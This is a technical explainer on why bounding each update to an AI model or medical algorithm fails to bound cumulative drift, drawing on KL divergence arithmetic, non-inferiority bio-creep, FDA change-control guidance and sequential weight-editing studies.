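# Why bounding each step of change fails to bound cumulative drift

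## How small permitted changes add up

Developers keep changing AI systems after release. They retrain models on new data, correct facts, add policies and patch faults, and some systems now propose changes to themselves. The usual check is to compare each new version with the one it would replace and approve it if the difference is small enough. Even if every replacement passes this check, cumulative drift, the difference between the current version and the original, can grow large. Whether it does depends mostly on how the changes combine and whether anything pulls the system back toward the original.

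In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) gave two open language models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, four updates in a row: training on 2,000 medical questions, training on 2,000 legal questions, a rule that files science and technology news under business, and 400 deliberately false facts mixed with 400 true ones. Before each update they declared which kind of query it should affect. Afterwards they measured drift as the share of multiple-choice decisions that differed from the original model's on queries outside all the declared areas. With ordinary training, drift reached 19.0% for Qwen and 41.1% for Llama. In a second chain they added a training penalty for departing from the decisions of the version just before, and drift reached 4.3% and 5.8%. When they ran the Qwen updates in a different order, drift peaked at 56.3% with ordinary training and never passed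 4.1% with the penalty.

Drift is the difference between the current system and the original one, in a stated measure of behaviour, performance or weights. In this chain, the measure is the share of changed decisions outside the declared areas. A per-step bound limits how far one update may move the system from the incumbent, the version in use when a developer proposes the update. A reference, or anchor, is a stored version that developers compare later versions with or pull them towards. In the penalised chain the reference moved, because each update stayed close to its own incumbent and the original played no direct part after the first step. A cumulative budget is a fixed total of change, or of error risk, allowed across all updates. A re-audit is a full evaluation repeated at intervals, in place of a check on the latest change alone.

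The penalised chain also indicates how much a re-audit can tighten the bound on drift. Usama and Qadir certified each update separately and added up the results, which guaranteed that drift was at most 12.0% for Qwen and 17.6% for Llama. Comparing the fourth version directly with the original lowered those bounds to 5.2% and 6.8%. Both pairs of bounds are valid, but the summed ones are looser because they have to allow for the steps combining in the worst way and they carry the sampling uncertainty of four audits instead of one.

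### Adding up distances

A distance in the mathematical sense obeys the triangle inequality: the direct route between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. Write f₀ for the original system, fₙ for the version after n updates, and d for the distance between two versions. If no single update moves the system by more than ε, then

d(f₀, fₙ) ≤ d(f₀, f₁) + d(f₁, f₂) + … + d(fₙ₋₁, fₙ) ≤ nε.

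A per-step bound also bounds the total change, but the bound on the total rises with every update. When change is measured as the share of queries that get a different decision, this follows from a short argument. If the first and last versions disagree on a query, at least one pair of neighbouring versions must disagree on it too, so the share that changed overall cannot exceed the sum of the shares that changed at each step. Usama and Qadir prove their lifetime bound this way. The total equals the sum when every update changes the decisions on different queries and no later update reverses an earlier change. At 5% per update, the bound reaches 100% after 20 updates and no longer limits the total change.

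Actual drift may be well below nε, depending on the directions of the updates. The system can be treated as a point in a high-dimensional space, such as the space of its weights, and each update as a move of length ε. If all n moves point the same way, the point ends up nε from where it started. If each move is at right angles to all the others, the distance is √n·ε, by Pythagoras' theorem. Independent moves in random directions also give a root-mean-square distance of √n·ε. With ε = 0.01 and 100 updates, the distance is 1 for aligned moves and about 0.1 for random ones.

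Drift at this slower rate still grows without limit. To cover a distance of 1, random moves of this size need about 10,000 updates, where aligned moves need 100. Doubling the distance doubles the number of aligned moves needed and quadruples the number of random ones. A developer who relies on the square root also assumes that the updates are independent of one another. Unrelated bug fixes may come close to meeting that assumption, but updates that are all meant to raise the same score probably do not, because whatever raised the score last time will often raise it again.

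*SAHOO* (2026), a proposed set of safeguards for systems that improve themselves in cycles, includes a proposition that expected drift grows at most linearly with the number of cycles when the average quality change is positive, and only as the square root of that number when the average is near zero. However, the derivation adds up the absolute sizes of the changes, which cannot cancel out. If each cycle raises or lowers quality by one point at random, the absolute changes sum to 100 points after 100 cycles, while the net change is typically around 10. The square-root rate holds for net change, where decreases offset increases, but it does not follow from a bound on the sum of absolute changes.

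### When the limit is on KL divergence

Language models produce probabilities, and developers often limit an update by how much it changes them; the KL penalties common in preference training are one example. KL divergence measures how far a distribution Q is from a distribution P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x and the unit is the nat. It is zero when the two distributions agree. It differs according to which distribution comes first, and it does not obey the triangle inequality, so the derivation above fails for it. Total variation does obey it. The total variation between P and Q is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event, and it lies between 0 and 1. If two versions of a model have a total variation of 0.07 on some prompt, then the probability of a refusal, or of any other outcome, differs between them by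 at most seven percentage points.

A simple example of how KL divergence accumulates is a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with variance 1 whose mean shifts with every update. The divergence between two such curves is half the squared distance between their means, so an update of 0.01 nats moves the mean by √0.02, or about 0.14. A second update of the same size and direction brings the total shift to 0.28 and the divergence from the original to 0.04 nats, twice the sum of the two steps. After n steps of ε nats each in the same direction, the divergence is n²ε. After 100 steps of 0.01 nats, the mean has moved by about 14 and the divergence is 100 nats, although the divergences of the individual steps add up to only 1 nat. If the steps take random directions instead, the squared distances add, and the expected total is nε, or about 1 nat.

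For small changes, KL divergence behaves like the square of a distance. Over n aligned steps of size ε, the total therefore grows as nε if ε is a distance and as n²ε if it is a KL divergence. For random steps, the corresponding rates are √n·ε and nε. A developer who keeps a running sum of KL readings gets about the right total for random steps, but understates the total for aligned steps by a factor of n.

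Bun and Steinke's *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) shows that the same arithmetic applies to differential privacy, a standard that limits how much one person's data can change the output of a computation. If k computations each have a privacy loss of at most ε, their combined loss is at most kε. Accepting a small probability that the limit fails lowers it to roughly √k·ε, though the permitted probability of failure grows about k-fold. The loss can grow quadratically when k people's records change instead of one, because the dataset has then moved k steps. A loss of ρ, in a measure related to KL divergence, can then reach k²ρ. Adding Gaussian noise to an answer attains that figure exactly, so no better general bound exists.

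Two steps can produce more total drift by changing the variance than by shifting the mean. In *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated the largest possible total when both may change. For small steps ε₁ and ε₂ it is approximately ε₁ + ε₂ + 2√(ε₁ε₂), or 4ε if the steps are equal. The multiple rises with step size. Two steps of 0.01 nats can total 0.0428, two of 0.1 can total 0.498, and two of 1 can total 8.14. The total is largest when all three means are equal and the variance shrinks along the same axis at both steps. *On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (2021) had given a looser limit of about 8ε for two equal small steps, which researchers in safe reinforcement learning used to extend a one-step safety guarantee over several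 steps. The 2026 limit of about 4ε halves the allowance they need.

Outside the Gaussian family, no fixed multiple of the per-step limit bounds the divergence after two steps. Suppose the original model gives some answer with probability one in a thousand, the second version gives it about once in 20 million times, and the third makes it almost impossible. The formula weights each change by the answer's probability in the earlier of the two versions, so the divergence at each step can be no more than 0.01 nats while the divergence between the original and the third version is over 200 nats. Yet the total variation between those two is only about 0.001, because the answer was rare to begin with. A large KL divergence need not mean a large change in what users see, which is a reason to translate KL limits into total variation before relying on them.

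Pinsker's inequality converts a limit on KL divergence into a limit on total variation, which is at most √(KL/2). A limit of 0.01 nats per update therefore keeps the total variation of each update to at most 0.071. *MMLA* (Zou and Donz, 2026) combines this with the triangle inequality to bound the drift of a model that updates itself while it works on a problem. The total variation between the first and last versions is at most the sum of the per-step values, and the expected value of any score between 0 and 1 can shift by no more than that. With the 0.01-nat limit, this bound is 0.99 after 14 updates and 1.06 after 15. Total variation can never exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing from the fifteenth update on.

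| Updates of 0.01 nats | Sum of the KL readings (also the expected total for random directions) | Total KL, aligned steps | Total variation allowed by the step limits | Actual total variation, aligned steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.056 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.141 | 0.112 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.707 | 0.520 |
| 15 | 0.15 | 2.25 | no limit | 0.711 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 100 | no limit | 1.000 |

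The last column, for the Gaussian with a moving mean, shows that small steps can actually produce large drift, so the guarantee is not merely pessimistic. After 15 aligned steps the two curves have largely separated, and after 100 they hardly overlap. To keep total variation below 0.1 over 100 updates, each update can add at most 0.001. By Pinsker's inequality, this means a KL limit of 0.000002 nats, 5,000 times tighter than the limit in the table.

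### When step limits are enough

Step limits cap the total change if they shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. Halving the limit at every update gives ε + ε/2 + ε/4 + …, which never exceeds 2ε. Limits of ε/t² for the t-th update add up to about 1.64ε. Limits of ε/t shrink too slowly, so their sum passes 7ε after 1,000 updates and keeps growing without bound, though more and more slowly.

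Usama and Qadir apply a 1/t² schedule to the probability that a certificate is wrong. They allot the t-th update an error probability of 6α/(π²t²), so the allotments never total more than α, however many updates follow. With α at 5%, the first update gets about 3% and the tenth about 0.03%. This schedule is practical for error risk because the number of samples a test needs grows only logarithmically as the allowed error probability shrinks. It is much more restrictive when applied to the size of each change. The hundredth update could move the system only one ten-thousandth as far as the first, so the schedule would not suit a developer who wants useful updates indefinitely.

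When the limits are in nats, they can also have a finite sum and still fail to bound the total drift. For small steps, KL divergence scales with the square of distance, and distances add, so the square roots of the limits must have a finite sum. For example, limits of 0.01/t² nats add up to only 0.016 nats, but their square roots shrink as 1/t, too slowly for a finite sum. If the Gaussian's mean moves as far as allowed in the same direction at each update, the divergence from the original is about 0.56 nats after 1,000 updates, about 34 times the sum of the limits, and it keeps growing without bound. Limits that shrink as 1/t⁴ would keep it bounded.

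The more practical condition is that each step also corrects part of the error already there. Let d(t) be the drift after t updates, and suppose that

d(t+1) ≤ λ·d(t) + ε, with λ below 1.

Each update adds at most ε of new drift and keeps only a fraction λ of the old. Starting from zero, drift after t updates is at most ε(1 + λ + λ² + … + λᵗ⁻¹), which stays below ε/(1 − λ) when λ < 1. With λ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that limit is 0.1. The bound is 0.065 after ten updates and 0.0995 after fifty, whereas fifty uncorrected updates could produce drift of 0.5. The limit rises as λ approaches 1. At λ = 0.99 it is already 1, and at λ = 1 there is no fixed limit because the bound becomes tε, which grows with every update.

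The correction has to pull towards the original or some other fixed point. The penalty in the opening chain pulled each version towards its immediate predecessor. This made ε smaller and helped a lot over four updates, but it left λ at 1, because each predecessor became the new target even if it had already drifted. A hundred such updates could still move the model far from the original.

Some measurements do show drift levelling off. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) studied drift within a conversation, where the weights stay fixed and the model gradually departs from the user's goal. At each turn they measured the KL divergence between several open models and GPT-4.1, their fixed reference. Divergence fluctuated around a level particular to each model instead of climbing, though these levels show that bounded drift can still be large. Reminders of the goal lowered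 the level; for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model the estimate fell from 20.4 to 17.6. To explain the levelling off, they proposed a recurrence much like the one above, with a restoring force they inferred because large divergences tended to precede falls. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because random noise produces the same pattern in a short series.

### Three reasons a step limit can fail

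In all the arithmetic so far, the gate (the procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed update) measures every change correctly and approves only what the rules permit. The total still grows because the permitted changes accumulate. Non-inferiority testing in medicine, which lets a new version perform slightly worse than its comparator, runs the same risk if the comparator is always the latest version.

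Wrong approvals also accumulate, even under rules that tolerate no loss. A gate that tests updates on a finite sample will sometimes pass one it should have stopped. If each bad candidate has a 5% chance of passing, and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 bad candidates passes. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), which concerns the software that surrounds a model and lets it act as an agent, gives a general bound that holds whether or not the steps are independent. The probability of accepting any bad step is at most the sum of the risks at each step. An error budget uses this bound to divide a fixed lifetime risk among the updates. For example, a 5% total risk divided equally over 100 updates allows each test a risk of 0.05%.

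Repeatedly checking the results of a single test has a similar effect. In a simulation by Usama and Qadir, an ordinary 95% confidence bound, recomputed after every five samples until the update passed, wrongly certified 33% of updates that were exactly at the limit. Tests designed for continuous monitoring wrongly certified 3.3% or fewer. Such tests reduce wrong approvals, but they don't prevent changes that the rules allow.

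Finally, the bounded quantity may not be the one that matters. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) constructs a chain of updates in which the gate makes no errors and every accepted update improves the measured score, yet the system gets worse each time. In the example, a benchmark of 100 tasks counts only answers given within a time limit. The original program solves all 100 tasks, but too slowly to score above 0. Each update makes the program fast on one more task and makes it fail on another. After 50 updates, the benchmark score has risen from 0 to 50, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from 100 to 50. The construction requires no adversary or attempt to fool the gate. It proves that such chains exist, but not how common they are. An easy remedy is to occasionally repeat the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would immediately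 reveal the loss.

Limits on a model's internals have similar gaps. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a near-zero change in a layer's weights does not rule out a large change in output if the activations, the intermediate values that flow into that layer, have shifted. Holding activations steady on a set of reference inputs does not rule it out either, because the weights can still change the response to other inputs. Since the argument uses upper bounds, it shows that these limits fail to rule out harm, not that harm follows. Zou and Donz note that KL limits have the same gap, because limiting divergence in the situations that arose during updating does not automatically limit it in situations the system has yet to meet. They add that a small change can be harmful, and no limit on size will catch that.

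Averages also hide drift. In Usama and Qadir's experiments, training the medical and legal updates separately moved accuracy outside the declared areas by at most 1.3 percentage points. Yet 7 to 13% of the decisions there switched between right and wrong, in nearly equal numbers each way, so a limit on lost accuracy would have allowed all of these changes. Their own measure also hid drift of this kind. One penalised update, trained only on false facts, changed just 5.3% of Qwen's decisions outside its declared area and 7.3% of Llama's, but it changed about nine in ten decisions on questions about entities close to the edited ones.

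## Approving successive versions of a medical algorithm

Statisticians studied how small permitted losses add up across drug trials before regulators had to approve updates to medical software. In a non-inferiority trial, investigators set a margin in advance for how much worse the new treatment may be than the existing one. They may accept a small loss because the new treatment is cheaper or easier to take. *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes bio-creep as a cycle in which each slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparator in the next trial and efficacy declines over time.

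Suppose a drug cures 80% of patients and the non-inferiority margin is five percentage points. Its successor may cure 75%, the next drug 70%, and the fourth successor 60%, although no trial allowed a loss of more than five points. Poorly run trials can make this worse, because when participants switch to the other treatment, the two groups look more alike and an inferior treatment passes more easily. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch, the chance of wrongly finding non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10% when investigators analyse all participants in the groups they were assigned to.

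The margins that investigators use leave room for large losses. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* explains that drug regulators typically want a new drug to keep at least half of the existing drug's effect. If each drug kept exactly half of its predecessor's effect, the third successor would have an eighth of the original effect. In trials of coronary stents and heart valves, *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* found that many margins allowed a risk more than 1.5 times the comparator's. Three generations at 1.5 times would multiply the risk by about 3.4. The margins permit these losses, but they are not measured declines in care. As a remedy, *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing the margin for migraine drugs partly on the comparator's trials against placebo, because placebo is a reference that does not get worse from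 one generation to the next.

### Six approval policies

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied bio-creep in software that makes diagnoses or predictions. The risk is greater with such software than with drugs, because a company can easily propose a new version every month. They judged each version by its sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition that it detects, and its specificity, the share of patients without the condition that it correctly clears. ContaCT, a program that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans, had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89% when it came up for approval.

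A candidate was acceptable if it was better than its comparator on at least one measure and no more than 0.05 worse on the other. The margin makes it possible to approve a version that improves one measure and merely maintains the other, which would be hard to prove with a margin of zero. Feng and colleagues compared six policies:

- Blind approves every update.
- Fixed keeps the first version and never approves another.
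- Reset tests each candidate against the last approved version, at the usual 5% error level.
- Baseline runs the same test against the first version.
- BAC, short for "bad approval count", tests each candidate against all earlier approved versions. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps.
- BABR, short for "bad approval and benchmark ratios", also tests against earlier approved versions, but it allows more errors after the software has clearly improved.

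An approval is wrong if the candidate is unacceptable compared with at least one previously approved version. BAC compares the candidate with those versions from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. An unacceptable candidate can be approved only if it passes the first comparison it should have failed, so the chance of a wrong approval is no greater than the error level of that one test. BAC can therefore run many comparisons for one candidate without dividing the error allowance among them.

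### Steady deterioration and lost gains

In the first simulation, every proposal was 0.025 worse than the current version on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, and the two measures switched roles with each proposal. Each proposal was acceptable compared with the version it would replace. But two approvals in a row lower both measures by 0.0125, so twenty lower them by 0.125, two and a half times the margin. A company could make such proposals in good faith, for example by simplifying the model to use fewer inputs or repeatedly fitting it too closely to its training data.

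Feng and colleagues ran this simulation for 200 time steps and repeated it 50 times. Reset approved about nine new versions on average, and performance fell by about 0.07 on each measure, somewhat more than the 0.055 calculated for nine approvals. Baseline, BAC and BABR each approved only about one new version, and performance fell by 0.011 or less.

Those three policies stopped early because they require an improvement as well as non-inferiority. The first proposal is better than the original on one measure, so it can pass. If the company then follows the alternating pattern, its second proposal is 0.0125 worse than the original on both measures, which is well within the margin but not an improvement on either. If the policies had required only non-inferiority to the original, they would have approved further versions until one measure had fallen by about 0.05.

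The second simulation gave a different ranking. Proposals improved for 15 steps, then alternately declined and improved in ten-step periods until step 100. In the table below, the number of bad approvals is the highest average reached in any 15-step window.

| Policy | Final specificity and sensitivity, steady deterioration | Bad approvals | Final specificity and sensitivity, rise and fall | Bad approvals |
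|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | no better than chance | not given | 0.712, 0.711 | 15.00 |
| Fixed | 0.787, 0.788 | 0 | 0.697, 0.697 | 0 |
| Reset | 0.719, 0.715 | 1.18 | 0.801, 0.801 | 0.02 |
| Baseline | 0.778, 0.779 | 0.06 | 0.749, 0.749 | 6.30 |
| BAC | 0.781, 0.778 | 0 | 0.799, 0.799 | 0 |
| BABR | 0.782, 0.777 | 0 | 0.799, 0.799 | 0 |

Baseline approved about 42 updates in the second simulation and lost much of the improvement it had already approved. The first version scored about 0.70 on both measures. After the software had reached 0.80, a candidate at 0.75 was still well above the first version, so Baseline let it replace the 0.80 version. Feng and colleagues describe Baseline as the worst policy here, but in their results Blind made more bad approvals and had slightly lower average performance.

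Reset did best in the second simulation. Its tests are more lenient than those of BAC and BABR, so it approved improvements sooner. It also did well because the declining proposals had no gain on one measure to offset a loss on the other. Reset will give very different results for a company that makes small trade-offs between the two measures.

Testing against all earlier approved versions prevents both failures. If the tests are correct, neither measure can fall more than 0.05 below the highest value any approved version has reached. This limit never drops, however many updates follow, and it rises when a version exceeds the previous best.

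### Tolerance and testing error

In the first simulation, every proposal met the rule when compared with the last approved version, so Reset's losses did not come from faulty tests. A perfect test would have approved every proposal, making Reset identical to Blind. Both measures would have fallen from about 0.79 to 0.5, the level of a coin toss, after about 46 approvals. Reset approved only nine because a gain of 0.0125 is hard to detect with limited data. With data from more patients, its tests would have been more accurate and it would have drifted faster.

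With a margin of zero, either measure could decline only through wrong approvals, which larger samples make rarer.

A stricter error level therefore slows the drift under Reset but does not stop it, because the policy keeps moving the comparator. Comparing every candidate with the original limits the tolerated loss, but the number of mistaken approvals can still grow. BAC limits the tolerated loss through its choice of comparators and the number of mistakes through its error budget.

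### How the error budget runs out

Alpha (α) is the permitted probability that a test wrongly rejects the hypothesis it challenges, which here means approving an unacceptable update. Alpha-spending divides a total α among several tests. In these simulations, the policies can test a candidate several times as data accumulate, so each candidate's α has to cover all of those tests. BAC also has to divide its total α among candidates.

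Dividing a budget of 0.2 equally over a window W of 15 steps, with one candidate per step, gives each candidate an allowance of about 0.013, compared with 0.05 under Reset. An ordinary single test with an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement needs about one and a half times as many patients at 0.013 as at 0.05.

BAC can reuse a candidate's allowance once that candidate's test has left the window. If the window were infinite, it could never reuse any. Dividing 0.2 equally among 200 candidates would leave 0.001 for each, and each test would need about two and a half times as many patients as a test at 0.05. If the sequence has no fixed end, the allowances have to shrink towards zero. The number of patients needed per test then grows slowly but without limit, so a company with a fixed amount of data per update eventually has almost no chance of getting even a good update approved, a loss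 of power called alpha-death.

A finite window avoids alpha-death by giving a weaker guarantee. BAC's guarantee allows an average of 0.2 bad approvals in each window of 15 steps. A run of 200 steps contains about 13 such windows, so the guarantee allows an average of about 2.7 bad approvals over the whole run, and that number keeps rising as updates continue. The guarantee also doesn't limit how bad each one is.

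BABR restores part of the budget when the software improves. An approved version becomes a new benchmark if tests show that it is better than the previous benchmark. The allowance in a window is 0.2 multiplied by one plus the number of new benchmarks, so two new benchmarks raise it to 0.6. Feng and colleagues count benchmarks instead of approvals because a company could otherwise get a larger allowance without improving anything, by switching back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable compared with the other.

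Stricter approval makes patients wait longer for better software. In a simulation where each proposal was four percentage points better than the current version on both measures, average sensitivity over 20 steps was 0.753 under BAC, 0.757 under BABR, 0.771 under Reset and 0.790 under Blind. When the company instead retrained the same model on a growing dataset, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 0.952, close to Blind's 0.958. But its average over the 40 steps was 0.825, compared with 0.922 for Blind, because it approved improvements later.

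Feng and colleagues conclude that neither BAC nor BABR can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between. This would combine an error budget with a periodic re-audit.

### When the patients change

BAC's guarantee assumes that the patient population stays the same. Feng and colleagues tested what happens when performance rises and falls over time and every proposal is, on average, worse than the current version. When the better version stayed better, BAC made very few bad approvals. When the ranking of versions changed, BAC ended with specificity and sensitivity of about 0.63, whereas keeping the first version would have given about 0.77. Some inferior versions had looked better during testing and then fell behind.

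In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) proposed a policy called L2A ("learning to approve") that does not assume a constant population. It weights many approval strategies, from cautious to optimistic, favoring those that have led to smaller prediction errors. It can also make the software abstain from a prediction, which counts as a fixed loss δ on a scale where the loss from a prediction lies between 0 and 1.

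L2A keeps the expected average loss at or below δ + ε, where δ is the loss from abstaining and ε is a chosen margin. If δ is 0.2 and ε is 0.05, the expected average loss is at most 0.25. The guarantee requires the population to change gradually enough that no candidate's expected loss rises by more than a set amount from recent periods to the next. This limits each step of change in the patients, not the software, and many such steps can still add up to a very different population. The guarantee can still hold because the loss from abstaining does not depend on who the patients are, so the policy can fall back on abstaining even if all the models have become unreliable.

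In simulations and on real data, L2A abstained more when performance often dropped and approved updates faster when conditions were stable. However, a low average error can hide a short period of poor predictions, and doctors get no help from the software when it abstains. The method also needs correct diagnoses for a new sample of patients in every period, which can be hard to obtain.

### Which version US regulators compare with

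The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including diagnostic software. Under its 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. A manufacturer that later modifies its own device must decide whether the modification requires another 510(k). It does if the modification could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, for better or worse, or is a major change to the intended use.

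FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) recommends comparing each modified version with the device in the manufacturer's most recently cleared 510(k), not with the previous minor release. If ten patches have followed the last clearance, the manufacturer should assess their cumulative effect and submit a new 510(k) when that effect crosses the threshold. The cleared device thus remains a fixed reference until FDA clears a newer version, and the cumulative effect of later changes is then assessed against that version.

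Clearances can also form a chain, in which each cleared device serves as the predicate for the next. The first device in the chain may be one already on sale before 28 May 1976. The process is less mechanical than Reset, because FDA reviews each submission and equivalence is not a fixed numerical margin. But the required comparison is with the chosen predicate, so small differences can accumulate along the chain, and the latest device may not be substantially equivalent to the first.

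Since December 2022, US law has also allowed FDA to authorise planned changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. After authorisation, the manufacturer can release updates that follow the plan without a new submission for each. FDA's reissued guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), keeps this three-part structure.

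The December 2024 edition of FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the last modified version. It also recommends that manufacturers describe the cumulative impact of all planned changes. In one hypothetical example, a company retrains software that warns of sudden deterioration in intensive-care patients. The company wants fewer false alarms, but sensitivity must stay within a non-inferiority margin of the original's. If the original detects 90% of cases and the margin is two percentage points, every later version must detect at least 88%. If each version were compared only with the previous one, five updates could reduce sensitivity to 80%.

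Comparing each new version with both the original and the previous one still allows earlier gains to disappear. Suppose sensitivity starts at 80%, rises to 90%, and then falls to 86%, 82% and 78% in successive updates. With a five-point margin, the last three versions all pass both comparisons, even though the final one has lost the entire gain. BAC would reject the version at 82% because it is eight points below the best approved version. A manufacturer could add the same protection to its plan by including the best earlier version among the comparators.

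FDA leaves manufacturers to propose the margins, statistical tests and expected frequency of updates in their plans. It asks how they will keep test data separate from development and what they will do if they reuse the same test data. Developers who reuse a test set can learn enough about it to fit the model to it, which inflates later results. If an update fails its acceptance criteria and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the plan should require the manufacturer to record the failure and withhold the update.

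The law also prevents updates made under a plan from immediately becoming the standard for other devices. A manufacturer that uses the updated product as a predicate must compare its new device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. Once FDA clears a later version that includes those changes, that version can serve as a predicate. For that clearance, FDA requests a summary of the changes and of the device's current performance, but it does not intend to review again whether each change was adequate. If each newly cleared version became the original for another plan with a two-point margin, three successive plans could permit a total loss of six points, unless FDA noticed the decline when it reviewed the later submissions.

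## Making thousands of edits to one model's weights

Researchers who work on model editing change a language model's weights often, because each edit corrects only a few facts and takes much less computation than retraining. The first edits usually work and leave the rest of the model intact. With many editing methods, however, after hundreds or thousands of edits the model loses the corrected facts and also fails at unrelated tasks.

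### How an edit works

The best-known editors are "locate-then-edit" methods, which treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) explain the procedure with a deliberately false fact, that the capital of Malaysia is Singapore.

1. The developer chooses which layers to edit, either by testing how much each layer contributes to recalling facts or by trying them all. Within a layer, the editor changes one weight matrix in the MLP, the part that processes each token separately. It works with the input that this matrix receives at the last token of the subject, "Malaysia".
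2. The editor searches for an output vector that would make the model answer "Singapore". The weights stay as they are during this search.
3. The editor changes the matrix so that the input for "Malaysia" produces the new vector, while the outputs for a sample of other inputs change as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution. The editor picks the weight change Δ that minimises

‖ΔK₁ − R‖² + ‖ΔK₀‖².

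K₁ holds the inputs for the new facts, R holds the changes in output that those facts need, and K₀ holds the inputs whose outputs should stay the same. The first term is small when the edit produces nearly the changes in R, and the second is small when the outputs for K₀ barely change. MEMIT, a widely used editing method, solves this problem for many facts at once, often in batches of 100. AlphaEdit, a later method, also projects Δ onto directions orthogonal to the inputs in K₀, which is meant to make ΔK₀ zero instead of just small.

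### What the limit on each edit covers

Researchers usually judge an editor on three scores. Efficacy is the share of edited questions that get the new answer, generalization is the same share for rephrased questions, and specificity measures whether behaviour on unrelated questions stays the same. For a sequence of edits, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, define specificity as requiring the model after update t to behave almost like the model after update t − 1 on unrelated inputs. This definition bounds the change at each step relative to the previous model.

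MEMIT's penalty likewise applies only to the latest Δ, so it doesn't account for how far earlier batches have already moved the protected outputs. It is also weaker than a true limit, because MEMIT can do more damage to other outputs when a new fact is hard to write.

### Growing norms

Gupta and colleagues made 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in 100 batches and tracked the norm of each edited matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The norm grew to more than ten times its original value with MEMIT and doubled with AlphaEdit, while the norms of matrices in unedited layers stayed the same. By the triangle inequality, the distance between each edited matrix and its starting point was more than nine times its original norm with MEMIT and at least equal to that norm with AlphaEdit.

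This growth matters because a transformer adds up the outputs of all its layers, so a few very large outputs can dominate the sum. In the unedited model, layer 8 contributed about 1% of the total length of these outputs. After 10,000 edits, it contributed 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT, and the five layers that MEMIT edited contributed 85% in total. Gupta and colleagues argue that larger outputs help an edit succeed by overriding other layers, but also block information the model needs for other tasks.

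Their remedy, ENCORE, changes MEMIT in two ways. First, it stops searching for a new output vector soon after the new answer becomes the most probable one. Llama-3-8B gave facts from its original training an average probability of 0.49, compared with 0.77 for facts that MEMIT had written, so MEMIT was making new facts more probable than necessary. Second, ENCORE penalizes the size of the weight change, ‖Ŵ − W₀‖², where Ŵ is the new matrix. After 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 89% of edits, compared with 50% under plain MEMIT. Average performance on six other tasks held up, but with only 100 questions per task, a small loss could have gone unnoticed.

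Gupta and colleagues call W₀ the original matrix, but it must be the matrix as it stood before each batch of edits. Their solution sets Ŵ to W₀ plus a change computed from the current batch alone. If W₀ were the matrix from before the first edit, each batch would erase all the previous ones, yet most of the 10,000 edits survived. The penalty therefore limits only the size of the latest step and doesn't pull the model back towards its original weights.

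A stronger penalty does not always solve the problem either. AlphaEdit already includes a penalty, and its norms still doubled. When Gupta and colleagues added the penalty to another editor, EMMET, it lowered the overall editing score without noticeably improving performance on other tasks. A heavy enough penalty would protect the model completely, but only by preventing the edits.

### Distorted singular directions

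A matrix can also move far from the original without changing its norm, for example by rotating. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, studied this kind of change with the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple maps. Each map takes one direction in the input, multiplies it by a number called a singular value, and sends it to one direction in the output. The dominant directions are those with the largest singular values.

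Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the MLP matrices in Llama-3-8B from only the dominant directions that together account for 5% of the sum of the singular values. The model kept about 63% of its performance on four language tasks. They then added random changes of equal size to different groups of directions, which did serious damage in the dominant group but made almost no difference in the weakest. The damage from an edit therefore depends on its direction as well as its size.

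They next made 2,000 edits with MEMIT in 20 rounds of 100. Performance was stable at first, fell rapidly after round 10 and had almost completely collapsed by round 20. By then, individual dominant directions were nearly at right angles to their original positions. The dominant part of the matrix as a whole still resembled the original until about round 15, so tracking it would have given no early warning. This timing makes it unclear how much of the collapse the rotation caused, though the experiment with random changes makes a causal role plausible.

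The remedy, REVIVE, filters the updates that another editing method produces. It expresses each update in terms of the singular directions of the original matrix and deletes every part that reads from or writes to a dominant direction. These protected directions come from the original matrix, so they stay fixed as edits accumulate. Since no single update has any effect in them, the sum of any number of updates has none either. Limiting each step bounds the total change in these directions because the change allowed per step is zero.

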